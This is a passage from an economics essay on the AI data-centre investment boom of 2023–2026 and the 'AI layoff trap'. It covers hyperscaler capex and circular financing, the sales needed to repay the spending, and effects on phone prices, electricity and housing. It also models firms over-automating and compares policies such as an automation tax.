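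In China the link between corporate demand and household welfare weakened greatly but did not disappear. Bankruptcies among developers that built unwanted flats should have corrected bad investment sooner. But the IMF reports that over half of private developers are in distress and that very few have left the market, because banks and officials keep giving them more time. A cement company that supplied these developers had paying customers for years, so it had no reason to ask whether anyone would live in the flats.

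Cutting investment would not by itself shift output to households. *Why curbing investment can backfire in China* (Xu, 2025) draws on Marx's point that returns on capital may never become income for consumers. If so, a builder who loses a job when investment is cut buys less, and nobody else buys more. Pettis is far more critical of Chinese investment, but his remedy also starts from who receives the income. In *Avoiding the Fall*, he calls transferring state assets to the private sector the most efficient way to raise household wealth quickly. Families that were given shares in a state steel company, for example, could spend the dividends, and would have a reason to object if the company kept building plants that added nothing to them.

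## The building of AI data centres, 2023–2026

In China, officials and state banks pushed investment far ahead of household demand. Private companies in the United States are now building ahead of demand too, mainly for AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend around $640 billion that year, and they now expect to spend $720–740 billion.

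At the third-quarter rate, the four companies' spending equals roughly 2.5 percent of American GDP, although some of it goes to sites abroad and some to other uses, such as Amazon's warehouses. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI-related spending on hardware and intellectual property will reach $1.4 trillion a year, almost 4 percent of the economy, by the end of 2027, according to C-Level Folha's *IA continua sendo força dominante de investimentos empresariais nos EUA em 2027* (2026). The central case in a Brookings paper is $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, including power systems as well as data centres, for an average of 3.63 percent of GDP. That share would be larger than the yearly share in two earlier American infrastructure booms, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

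Even with this construction, the United States invests a far smaller share of GDP than China. American private investment of all kinds is under 18 percent of GDP, well below any plausible golden rule rate. The country as a whole isn't investing too much, but it may be building the wrong things, or building for demand that doesn't materialise.

### How much of American growth comes from AI

Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6 percent, as Wiseman reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Those figures come from the government's first estimate, which put GDP growth at 3.4 percent, and the second estimate raised GDP growth to 4.3 percent.

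Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of recent U.S. growth to AI-related investment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Others put the contribution close to zero because so much of the equipment is imported. When a company imports a server, American GDP doesn't change. Only what the company pays people in the United States, such as the data centre's builders, adds to GDP.

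The economist James Hamilton called the net contribution "more modest" for this reason in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) uses the second estimate and finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. This comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly American work, so the true net figure is probably above zero.

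Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) describes AI investment as holding back American growth, citing a calculation by the analysis firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. This is misleading because the same equipment also counts as investment, which adds to GDP. The quarter was also unusual because buyers were rushing to buy before a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products due on December 4.

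The figure net of imports is a better guide to how much income the boom creates for people in the United States. Much of the money spent on imports goes to East Asia, where the chips come from. But the gross figure is a better guide to whose orders the world's factories are filling, and by that measure AI companies have become very important customers. A Taiwanese chip factory has to respond to their orders whether or not those orders raise American GDP.

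### How the companies pay for it

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, first paid for data centres out of the profits of their existing businesses. Google could use money from search advertising, and Amazon could use money from its shops and cloud services. Households had helped to supply that money, directly or through advertisers, by buying things such as shoes and holidays. Those purchases were not evidence that households wanted data centres.

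In 2025, AI-focused companies' investment outgrew their cash flow, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). They turned to outside investors, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised almost $85 billion by issuing shares in the second quarter of 2026. The five hyperscalers (the four companies above and Oracle) owed 3 percent of the outstanding dollar debt of financially strong companies at the end of 2025, but they accounted for over 15 percent of the new debt these companies issued in 2026 up to early May. The hyperscalers' bond sales should exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's, as Dow Jones reports in *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

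A third method keeps much of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. A separate company, set up for one project, borrows the money to build a data centre. Lenders are willing to finance it because the hyperscaler signs a long lease or guarantees the debt. The hyperscaler does not borrow anything itself, but it has promised to pay for years. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' debts and commitments of this sort at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and does not represent losses.

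Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company. The AI company spends the money on renting computers from a cloud company, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's chips. The cloud company now has $10 billion in sales and the chip maker has $8 billion. Both can show investors that demand is growing, but all the money came from the chip maker, and no household or ordinary business has bought anything yet.

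Like Scott Alexander's steel and robot companies, the chip maker needs outside money to pay for anything the loop doesn't make. Its shares in the AI company will be worth $10 billion only while people expect outsiders to buy the AI company's services. The investment may still be sensible. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing capacity, and Anthropic has since found many paying customers.

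Circular finance makes it harder to tell how much demand comes from outside the companies funding one another. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another.

Ordinary accounting can also make a building boom look more profitable than it will turn out to be. A company that pays $100 million for chips with a useful life of five years records a cost of $20 million a year, while the chip maker records the whole $100 million as revenue at once. If the chips cost $30 million to make, the two companies' combined profit in the first year rises by $50 million, even if the chips have earned nothing. This is Kalecki's point that owners as a group earn what they invest. Investors who take the chip maker's profit as a sign that AI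 is profitable are partly counting their own investment as a return.

### What sales would make it pay

Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reported in Fortune in November 2026. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

The comparison makes Anthropic look more reckless than it is, because its revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. If, for illustration, the commitments fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, a third more than its revenue at the current rate. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the latest quarter, down from 144 percent in the quarter before. The danger is that growth stops while the payments remain due. The $895 billion also isn't extra demand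 on top of the hyperscalers' building, since much of it is presumably what they will charge Anthropic to use the data centres they build.

The best-known estimate of the sales needed across the industry comes from *AI's $600B Question*, published in 2024 by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn started with the $150 billion a year that the chip maker Nvidia then expected to sell. He doubled it, assuming that chips are half the cost of a data centre and that energy, buildings and generators are the rest. He then doubled it again because the businesses that rent the computers need a 50 percent gross margin. The result was $600 billion in sales to end customers for each year of building at that pace.

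The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about $730 billion. Cahn's second doubling alone turns that into almost $1.5 trillion of sales over the life of the equipment. The rule is crude. It includes no return for investors who have to wait for their money, and it doesn't say how long the equipment lasts, which matters a great deal. If I is the cost of the equipment, r the yearly return that investors want and n the number of years the equipment lasts, it has to earn, after running costs, a yearly amount of

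I × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

If investors want a 10 percent return and half of sales revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, sales must be twice that return.

| Useful life of the equipment | Yearly sales needed to pay for 2026's spending |
|---|---|
| 4 years | $461 billion |
| 6 years | $335 billion |
| 10 years | $238 billion |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The Bank of England notes in its July report that innovation could quickly make AI chips obsolete, but that shortages have kept older chips in demand. Buildings last longer, though a data centre that can't support the newest chips can also become outdated. Most of the debt so far has paid for buildings and facilities and runs for more than ten years, so some borrowers could still be repaying it after their data centres have lost much of their value.

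Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. If the assets bought in 2026 have a useful life of six years, the two companies' sales would have to triple to justify that year's spending alone. This understates the growth needed, because the spending of 2025 and 2027 has to earn a return too. But it also leaves out the revenue of other companies that sell AI services, and the money Google and Meta can earn by using AI to target advertising better. Tripling doesn't seem far-fetched, since Anthropic's revenue would triple within nine months at its latest growth rate.

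If the four companies kept spending $730 billion every year, the sales needed to pay for the data centres would eventually reach about $2 trillion a year, or 9 percent of everything American households now buy. Individual subscriptions can't plausibly bring in that much, because every household in the country would have to pay about $15,000 a year. Most of the buyers would have to be businesses around the world, and they would pay only if AI increased their sales or reduced their other costs. The largest cost they could reduce is wages. If they did, the money for the data centres would come partly out of the incomes of the households that are the final consumers.

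In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper largely completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. This leaves plenty of room for more business use, which could mean that there is a large untapped market or that most firms don't need AI much. A Richmond Fed article on whether the investments will pay off cites three outcomes that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr considers possible. In one of them, firms adopt little AI and investors never get their returns.

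### Phones, electricity and houses

The building of data centres already affects households through the price of memory chips. Data centres, phones and computers all need memory, and factories can't expand quickly. According to the market research firm IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026. It expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent that year and to fall again in 2027.

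On those figures, people will spend about 11 percent more on phones in 2026 and get 14 percent fewer of them. Part of the 29 percent rise in the average price probably comes from cheap models disappearing, so the price of a given phone may rise by less. But losing those models also harms the people who buy them. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

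Someone who can pay $1,000 for a phone can absorb a higher memory price, but someone with $150 may have to keep a broken phone or go without. Memory makers are selling to whoever has money, as link 4 allows, and here phone buyers are competing with a company that is spending partly borrowed money on sales it expects to make in 2028. Some of the memory will run services that the same people use, and anyone who gets free medical or legal advice from a chatbot may gain more than a better phone would have given them, though they still need a phone to ask for it.

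Prices of other computer equipment have risen too. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that computers and related equipment, which used to get cheaper, rose in price at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Carollo and colleagues find that the price effects of AI, including more expensive software, have been large enough to raise headline inflation. If the central bank keeps interest rates higher as a result, people who never buy a computer may also be affected.

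The evidence on electricity bills is more mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations in advance to be available. The price in its auction for 2025–26 was more than nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or 63 percent, to existing and forecast data centres. Customers therefore had to help pay for the expected demand of some data centres that did not yet exist.

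But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing it. Both findings can be right, because a data centre that uses spare capacity can make electricity cheaper for its neighbours, whereas one that requires new power stations, or arrives before they are ready, makes it more expensive. Construction is now on a much larger scale than in most of the years the study covers, so the PJM result is probably the better guide to places where data centres cluster.

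Ma reports in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* (2026) that spending on data centres and other information-processing hardware now exceeds investment in housing. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters. A new house serves a household directly, but a data centre serves households only if its owner finds customers.

It is unclear how much AI has reduced home building. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) says that data centres displaced home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. AI may have helped raise those rates, since companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars compete with home buyers for savings. In July the Bank of England saw little evidence that AI companies were pushing other borrowers out of the market. By November it thought AI investment might be helping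 to raise real interest rates around the world.

Baker doubts the common view that AI explains most of the rise of about one percentage point in ten-year US government borrowing costs over the past year. He suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. He puts more weight on data centres' competition for workers and materials. Businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. The deportation of many workers has also made the shortage worse.

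### A delayed link or a boom that feeds itself

On a reassuring reading, a company that builds data centres nobody needs will lose money, its lenders will stop lending, and the builders, chips and electricity will go to other uses. The link between corporate demand and household welfare would then work with a delay, as it does for any factory. Private American investors should also correct mistakes sooner than the Chinese banks and officials who propped up failing developers.

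Investors are paying attention. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange's main index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, Dow Jones reports, though prices later partly recovered. Lenders have also begun to charge weaker AI-linked borrowers more relative to safe borrowers. Neither would happen if finance flowed to any company with an AI label. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year shows that the outside demand is real.

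Less reassuringly, cheap finance and firms' expectations about one another may keep the building going for years. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, measured optimism about AI from what executives of public companies said when discussing quarterly results. They found that growth in capital spending and research funding had come entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This doesn't prove that the companies are mistaken, since optimists would invest first even if they were right. But it means the boom depends on the beliefs of a few very rich firms, some of which can use profits from their older businesses to cover AI losses for a long time.

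Investment forecasts have also changed much faster than household budgets do. Analysts' average forecast for hyperscalers' investment in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by July 2026. Each increase leads chip makers and power companies to expect more sales and order more equipment. Companies may also build just to keep up with each other, like the mine owners in Tugan-Baranovsky's economy.

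Interest rates have risen, so calling borrowing "cheap" needs some qualification. But at the time of the Bank of England's July report, lenders were still charging financially strong companies little more than they charged the government. A hyperscaler can also cope with a higher rate better than a young couple looking for a mortgage.

The first reading is probably right about how overbuilding would end. Companies cannot fund data centres forever on the basis of other companies' forecasts, and too much money leaves the loop of suppliers and customers for it to keep running without money from outsiders. But the losses would also fall on people who had not misjudged demand, including British workers who could lose their jobs without ever having bought an AI share. The Bank of England modelled a 45 percent fall in American share prices over six quarters, along with higher corporate borrowing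 costs and a weaker dollar, and found that together these would lower British GDP by 2.2 percent.

The second reading better explains the effects in the meantime. A correction in 2029 would free memory for cheap phones too late for someone who needed one in 2026. American families who couldn't buy a refrigerator in 1943 at least had war bonds to spend afterwards. Families who can't afford a phone because memory has gone to data centres get no such claim on later output, unless they own shares in the companies that outbid them. If the forecasts come true, better and cheaper services may compensate them. If not, they will have gone without the phone for nothing, and may also be exposed to losses through pension funds that lent money for the data centres.

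## The AI layoff trap: firms that cut their own customers' incomes

If companies keep building data centres at the present rate, much of the money may have to come from wages that businesses no longer pay. One might expect businesses to stop cutting payroll before they ruined their own market, since they need customers who can afford to buy. Link 3, the claim that households have the income to buy, would then hold without intervention. The usual example is Henry Ford, who in January 1914 more than doubled the minimum pay at his car factory to $5 a day, supposedly so that his workers could buy his cars.

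### Ford's five-dollar day

Ford had about 14,000 workers in 1913 and made 248,307 cars. If every worker had bought a new Ford that year, together they would have bought less than 6 percent of the company's output.

The extra sales would not have covered the raise either. The company expected the higher pay to cost $10 million in 1914, about half of its forecast profit. If the raise had led all 14,000 workers to buy a Model T at that year's price of $550, the company would have taken in $7.7 million and kept about $2.4 million at its earlier margin of 31 percent. Michigan Public (2014) describes these extra customers as a welcome by-product of the raise rather than Ford's main motive.

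Ford's real difficulty was keeping workers. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports 370 percent turnover in 1913, when 50,448 workers left a workforce that averaged 13,623. A tenth of the workforce was absent on a typical day. Most jobs took only minutes to learn, but they were dull and exhausting, and most of the men who left just stopped turning up. After the raise, turnover fell to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915. Ford also came to reserve the higher rate for workers who had stayed at least six months, which makes much more sense as a way to keep workers than as a way to sell cars. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, also stresses that the assembly line needed a steady crew.

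Lower turnover can't be the whole explanation, and harder work probably mattered more. A recession had made workers more reluctant to leave anyway, and Raff and Summers estimate that savings on training covered only about 6 percent of the cost of the raise, or 19 percent on the most favourable figures. One foreman recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". The company made 15 percent more cars a day with 14 percent fewer workers, and its profit rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914.

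Raff's later paper, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (2009), found even these explanations implausible and argued that Ford was sharing profits with workers who might otherwise have acted together against the company. On any of these accounts, Ford was paying for workers' conduct in the factory rather than their potential spending.

Other Detroit carmakers could have sold cars to Ford's better-paid workers without raising their own workers' pay. One company's treasurer told a newspaper that men Ford couldn't hire would have to work elsewhere at the prevailing wage.

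### Why each firm cuts too many jobs

The same reasoning applies to layoffs, because most of the spending a laid-off worker cuts would have gone to firms other than the one that laid them off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) models this problem.

The model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm has the same number of tasks, and one worker does each task for a wage w. AI can do the task for c, so automating it saves

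s = w − c

A worker who loses a job replaces a fraction η of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others, and firms automate the easiest first. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs an extra kα, where k measures the integration friction.

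All the firms sell at one market price, which adjusts until everything they produce finds a buyer. When spending falls, every firm therefore loses the same amount of revenue, including a firm that has laid off nobody. If ᾱ is the average share of tasks that firms automate, automation changes firm i's profit per task by

sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − (k/2)αᵢ²

When the firm automates one more task, it gains the whole saving s and pays the whole integration cost kα. But it loses only ℓ/N in revenue, because the rest of the lost spending falls on its rivals. It keeps automating until the gain no longer covers the cost:

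s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms chose together, they would have to count the whole of ℓ, and would stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers replace 30 percent of their lost pay. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. Setting k to 1 gives the following results.

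| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | +0.061 | 76 |
| Two | 53% | +0.046 | 63 |
| Five | 63% | +0.022 | 56 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51 |

When there are very many firms, workers lose almost half their income and owners gain nothing, because lower sales and the cost of integrating AI use up all of each firm's savings.

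In this model, a firm's best choice is to automate 63 percent whatever the others do, so a warning that layoffs will destroy demand gives it no reason to automate less. Suppose five firms agree to stop at 35 percent, and each gains 0.061 per task. If one breaks the agreement and automates 63 percent, its gain rises to 0.100 and the others' falls to 0.042. If instead four automate 63 percent and one holds back, that one ends up 0.017 worse off than before anyone had AI.

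The outcome is starker without integration costs. If AI costs 0.6 per task, workers spend 80 percent of their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs replace only a tenth of their pay, two competing firms would automate every task. Each would lose 0.32 per task by doing so.

Competition makes the damage worse, because a firm with more rivals bears a smaller part of the lost sales. The consumer-sovereignty argument relies on competition to punish waste in link 1, the claim that a firm's requests to AI serve its sales, but competition also weakens link 3. More productive AI doesn't help the firms either. Each one expects to win customers from its rivals by producing more, but when they all do, market shares don't change.

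### A basic income, shares for workers, or a tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge a policy by whether it leads firms to make the choices that would be best for all of them together. With five firms and the same numbers, their formulas give these results.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share best for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
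| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of profits | 61% | 35% |
| Laid-off workers replace 60% of lost pay | 66% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with or without a job. It raises sales by the same amount however many jobs a firm cuts, so cutting one more job remains just as attractive. It may even widen the gap, because higher sales attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A payment only to people who lose their jobs does reduce the spending lost with each layoff.

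A tax on profits also fails, because if a firm keeps 70 percent of whatever it earns, the choice that gives the highest profit before tax still gives the highest profit after it.

Profit sharing returns some of the saved wages to workers, who spend part of the money on the industry's products. But firms won't do this voluntarily, because workers spend 50 cents of each dollar on those products and, with five firms, only 10 cents comes back to the firm that paid. Ford would have recovered even less by raising wages so that its workers could buy its cars.

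Firms could also agree to automate less. If four of the five did so, they would choose an automation rate of 42 percent. But each would still gain by leaving the agreement, and firms can't easily check how much their rivals have automated. Such an agreement might also break competition law.

The automation tax works because it charges a firm for the sales its layoffs take from other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.28 here. The government can spend the revenue on retraining. If workers then find new jobs more easily, the right tax becomes smaller. If their new jobs paid more than the ones they lost, the tax would become a subsidy, because automation would then increase other firms' sales.

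To tax automation, the government would have to define an automated task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, but a new company that uses AI from its first day has no former workers to count. A country that taxed automation when others did not might also drive it abroad.

The table compares policies by the firms' total profit, so it doesn't show which are best for households. A basic income leaves firms automating 63 percent of tasks, but a large enough one could still restore what households can buy, as link 3 requires. The tax would leave workers with 76 percent of their old income unless the government used the revenue to help them.

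### What happens to the money firms save

The saved wages go partly to the firms' owners and partly to the companies that supply the AI. In the basic model, neither spends any of this money on the industry's products. This is a reasonable simplification for one industry. If restaurant owners spend the saved wages on boats, restaurants get none of that money, but boatbuilders elsewhere in the economy do.

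The model's single industry also causes a problem in the other direction, because no real industry receives half of workers' spending. If workers spent 5 percent of their income on its products, ℓ would be only 0.035, and firms acting together would automate 66.5 percent of tasks, hardly less than they would choose separately. Other industries would lose most of the sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore say that a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs anywhere reduce sales everywhere. That is fair, but a model of the whole economy would also have to count what owners and AI companies spend across all industries.

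In an extension of the model, owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend half, an industry of five firms automates 58 percent of tasks instead of 63 percent. With very many firms, the share is still 70 percent, because almost all of what a firm's owners spend goes to its rivals.

In this model, firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until everything is sold. Suppose outside customers spend 0.6 for each unit of output, and workers spend 0.5. The price is then 1.1, and workers buy 45 percent of the output. After firms automate 70 percent of tasks, workers spend only 0.255, the price falls to 0.855, and workers buy 30 percent. Outside customers get the rest for the same money as before. Workers therefore get a third less, but a measure of total output would show no change.

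The model has no central bank or treasury to respond when layoffs reduce spending. If they kept total spending constant, one firm's layoffs would no longer reduce other firms' sales. Firms would still automate 70 percent of tasks, but that would also be the best choice for them as a group. The trap therefore depends on policy allowing total spending to fall. Preventing that fall might still not help the people who lost their jobs, since people who kept theirs could make up the lost spending.

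Wages could also fall, making workers cheaper to keep. If the wage dropped from 1 to 0.6, very many firms would automate 30 percent of tasks instead of 70, but the workers who kept their jobs would earn 40 percent less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic solution, which it clearly is for households.

### Say's law and its critics

In February 2026, an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah imagined such a crisis in a memo dated June 2028. In this scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other companies respond by buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and American share prices fall by 38 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the essay alarmed Wall Street. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal.

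Many of the replies go back to Say's law. In an example from Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand*, Joe makes shoes, Sally makes pizza, and each pays for the other's product with their own. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) applies the idea to an economy where AI does far more of the work. Owners can't earn billions from a vast supply of goods unless somebody buys them, so prices must fall until most people can afford a great deal.

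That conclusion doesn't follow, because the buyers could be other owners, governments or firms, as in Tugan-Baranovsky's economy. Suppose Sally buys a machine that makes both shoes and pizza. She can consume everything she produces, so supply matches demand, but Joe has nothing to trade.

Citrini's essay describes "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Albrecht (2026) replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that if the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, those 10 percentage points of income go to owners, who spend some and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. The hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on data centres are also demand.

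This is a good answer to the claim that the whole economy must collapse, but a much weaker defence of link 3. If workers' spending falls and data-centre spending rises by the same amount, total demand stays the same, but a cloud company has replaced households as the buyer. Firms can also pay for such investment from their profits, without workers' savings.

Investment also doesn't rise automatically when people save more. Suppose 10 percent of national income moves from workers with a marginal propensity to consume of 0.9 to owners with one of 0.4. Consumption falls by 5 percent of national income. To replace that, American private investment would have to rise by more than a quarter while firms see consumers spending less. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how demand could collapse if the owners already have enough of most things and won't buy more even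 at lower prices. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas has also discussed why such a collapse is unlikely.

Connolly (2026) rejects Say's law outright for an economy that uses money, citing the technology boom of the late 1990s as evidence. Companies invested because they expected future sales, so the promise of new supply raised demand by more than that supply would later justify. In the summer of 2000 company leaders realised that the customers would not be there, and demand fell just as the new capacity arrived. A slump is possible because sellers who receive money don't have to spend it straight away, but this doesn't show that AI will cause one.

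### Would lower prices make up for lower wages?

Albrecht says falling prices naturally slow the spiral of layoffs. Cheaper production makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money for other things. For someone who keeps a job, lower prices could easily outweigh a pay cut. If a worker's pay falls by 20 percent and prices fall by 30 percent, the worker can buy 14 percent more than before.

Lower prices help less if a person has no wage, or if their largest bills don't fall. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, points out that AI may do little to lower the cost of housing, health care or education, and that mortgage payments stay the same when other prices drop. In one of Chen's examples, a borrower earns one and a half times what they owe in debt payments, and a permanent 20 percent cut in income raises their chance of default in a year from about 2 percent to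 18 percent. Lower prices also depend on competition, because a firm with few rivals can keep the savings.

Albrecht also expects people to keep finding work, because of comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care. Time the AI spends on care is time it can't spend on coding, where its advantage is larger, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If the AI costs $20 an hour to run and does ten hours' worth of care in each, nobody will pay a person more than $2 an hour for the same care. People will do well only if AI remains scarce enough to have better uses, or if customers value having a person do the work. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall for some tasks.

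### Governments can supply the missing demand

Dean Baker argues in a CEPR commentary that fears about mass joblessness contradict fears about government debt. If AI takes most of the jobs, the economy can produce more than people are buying. Until spending exceeds what the economy can produce, a government can create money and spend it without causing inflation, because idle workers and machines can meet the extra demand. A shortage of young workers to support pensioners also matters much less if machines can do most of the work.

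Probably the strongest reply to the layoff trap is that governments can act to stop total spending from collapsing. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* also calls an AI-driven crash unlikely and says that policymakers would know how to deal with one. An article on the investor site Finviz adds that the Federal Reserve still has room to cut interest rates.

But the choice of tool affects which households benefit. Lower interest rates encourage companies to build and people with secure jobs to borrow. They do little for someone who has just lost a job and can't get a loan. Direct payments would reach that person if the government made them. Baker also suggests a higher minimum wage, a shorter working week, and weaker patents and copyrights, which would let competition pass more of the gains on to consumers.

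All of these could work, but they would rely on voters and officials, rather than firms' need for customers, to protect household income. Voters and officials did this through rationing and taxes in the Second World War.

### Two other models from 2026

Chen's model produces an actual spiral, which the layoff trap does not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's firms choose their level of automation once, and falling sales don't lead them to cut more jobs. Chen assumes that they do. In simplified form, the labour share changes each year by

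new tasks for people − tasks lost to AI − further automation by firms whose sales have fallen short

If new tasks appear quickly enough, the labour share holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly, it falls and then settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a threshold rate, the last term dominates and the labour share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes. Chen describes this as a stress test rather than a forecast.

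The model's last term needs more support. A firm with falling sales has a reason to cut costs, but it also has less money for new systems and less work to automate. Chen also assumes, for no evident reason, that the shares of income workers and owners spend add up to 100 percent, so if workers spend 90 percent of their income, owners spend exactly 10 percent of theirs. Chen does give "ghost GDP" a sensible definition, as the gap between growth in output and growth in labour income. That gap can exist because the income workers don't receive goes to owners instead of disappearing.

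*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) presents a model with a bad outcome even though there is no shortage of demand. Prices adjust freely, and everything the economy produces is used. Households differ in skill and wealth, and save to protect themselves against bad luck. The model compares the long-run economy with and without automation, under two sets of assumptions.

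| Change due to automation | Bad scenario | Good scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Household consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Wage income of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |
| Wage income of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |

The bad scenario assumes that AI makes equipment obsolete so fast that capital depreciates at 19 percent a year instead of 6, and that automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up. If automation made moving up easier instead, consumption would be almost twice as high with the same amount of automation. So these figures depend heavily on assumptions about retraining and obsolescence, which nobody has measured well.

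Even in the good scenario, where total consumption rises by 18 percent, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less, because they lose wages and own almost none of the capital that gains. Say's law holds and every market clears in this economy, but link 3 still weakens for these households.

Bayraktar also estimates that an extra dollar of AI profit raises consumption by only 1.6 cents, and places the current American economy just on the bad side of the line between the two scenarios. This placement assumes that the workers most exposed to AI lose 2.5 cents in pay for each dollar of AI profit. If they lost 2 cents, the economy would fall on the good side.

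### Has household income fallen because of AI?

There is no good evidence yet that AI has reduced the income of American households as a whole. Household spending was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, although people can keep spending for a while on savings and credit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that job losses as large and as fast as their model needs have not happened.

The labour share of American business output was 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that Bayraktar cites. Output per hour had risen 2.9 percent over the year, but hourly pay after inflation fell 0.5 percent in the quarter. Owners may be taking most of the gains, though a jump in prices can also cause a one-quarter fall in real pay. The labour share also began falling long before today's AI, and Chen puts the decline at about 19 percent since the peak in 1960.

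Some companies have cut jobs and given AI as the reason. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. American technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a main cause in more than half the cases, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Those layoffs were large for one industry but affected fewer than one in a thousand American workers. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

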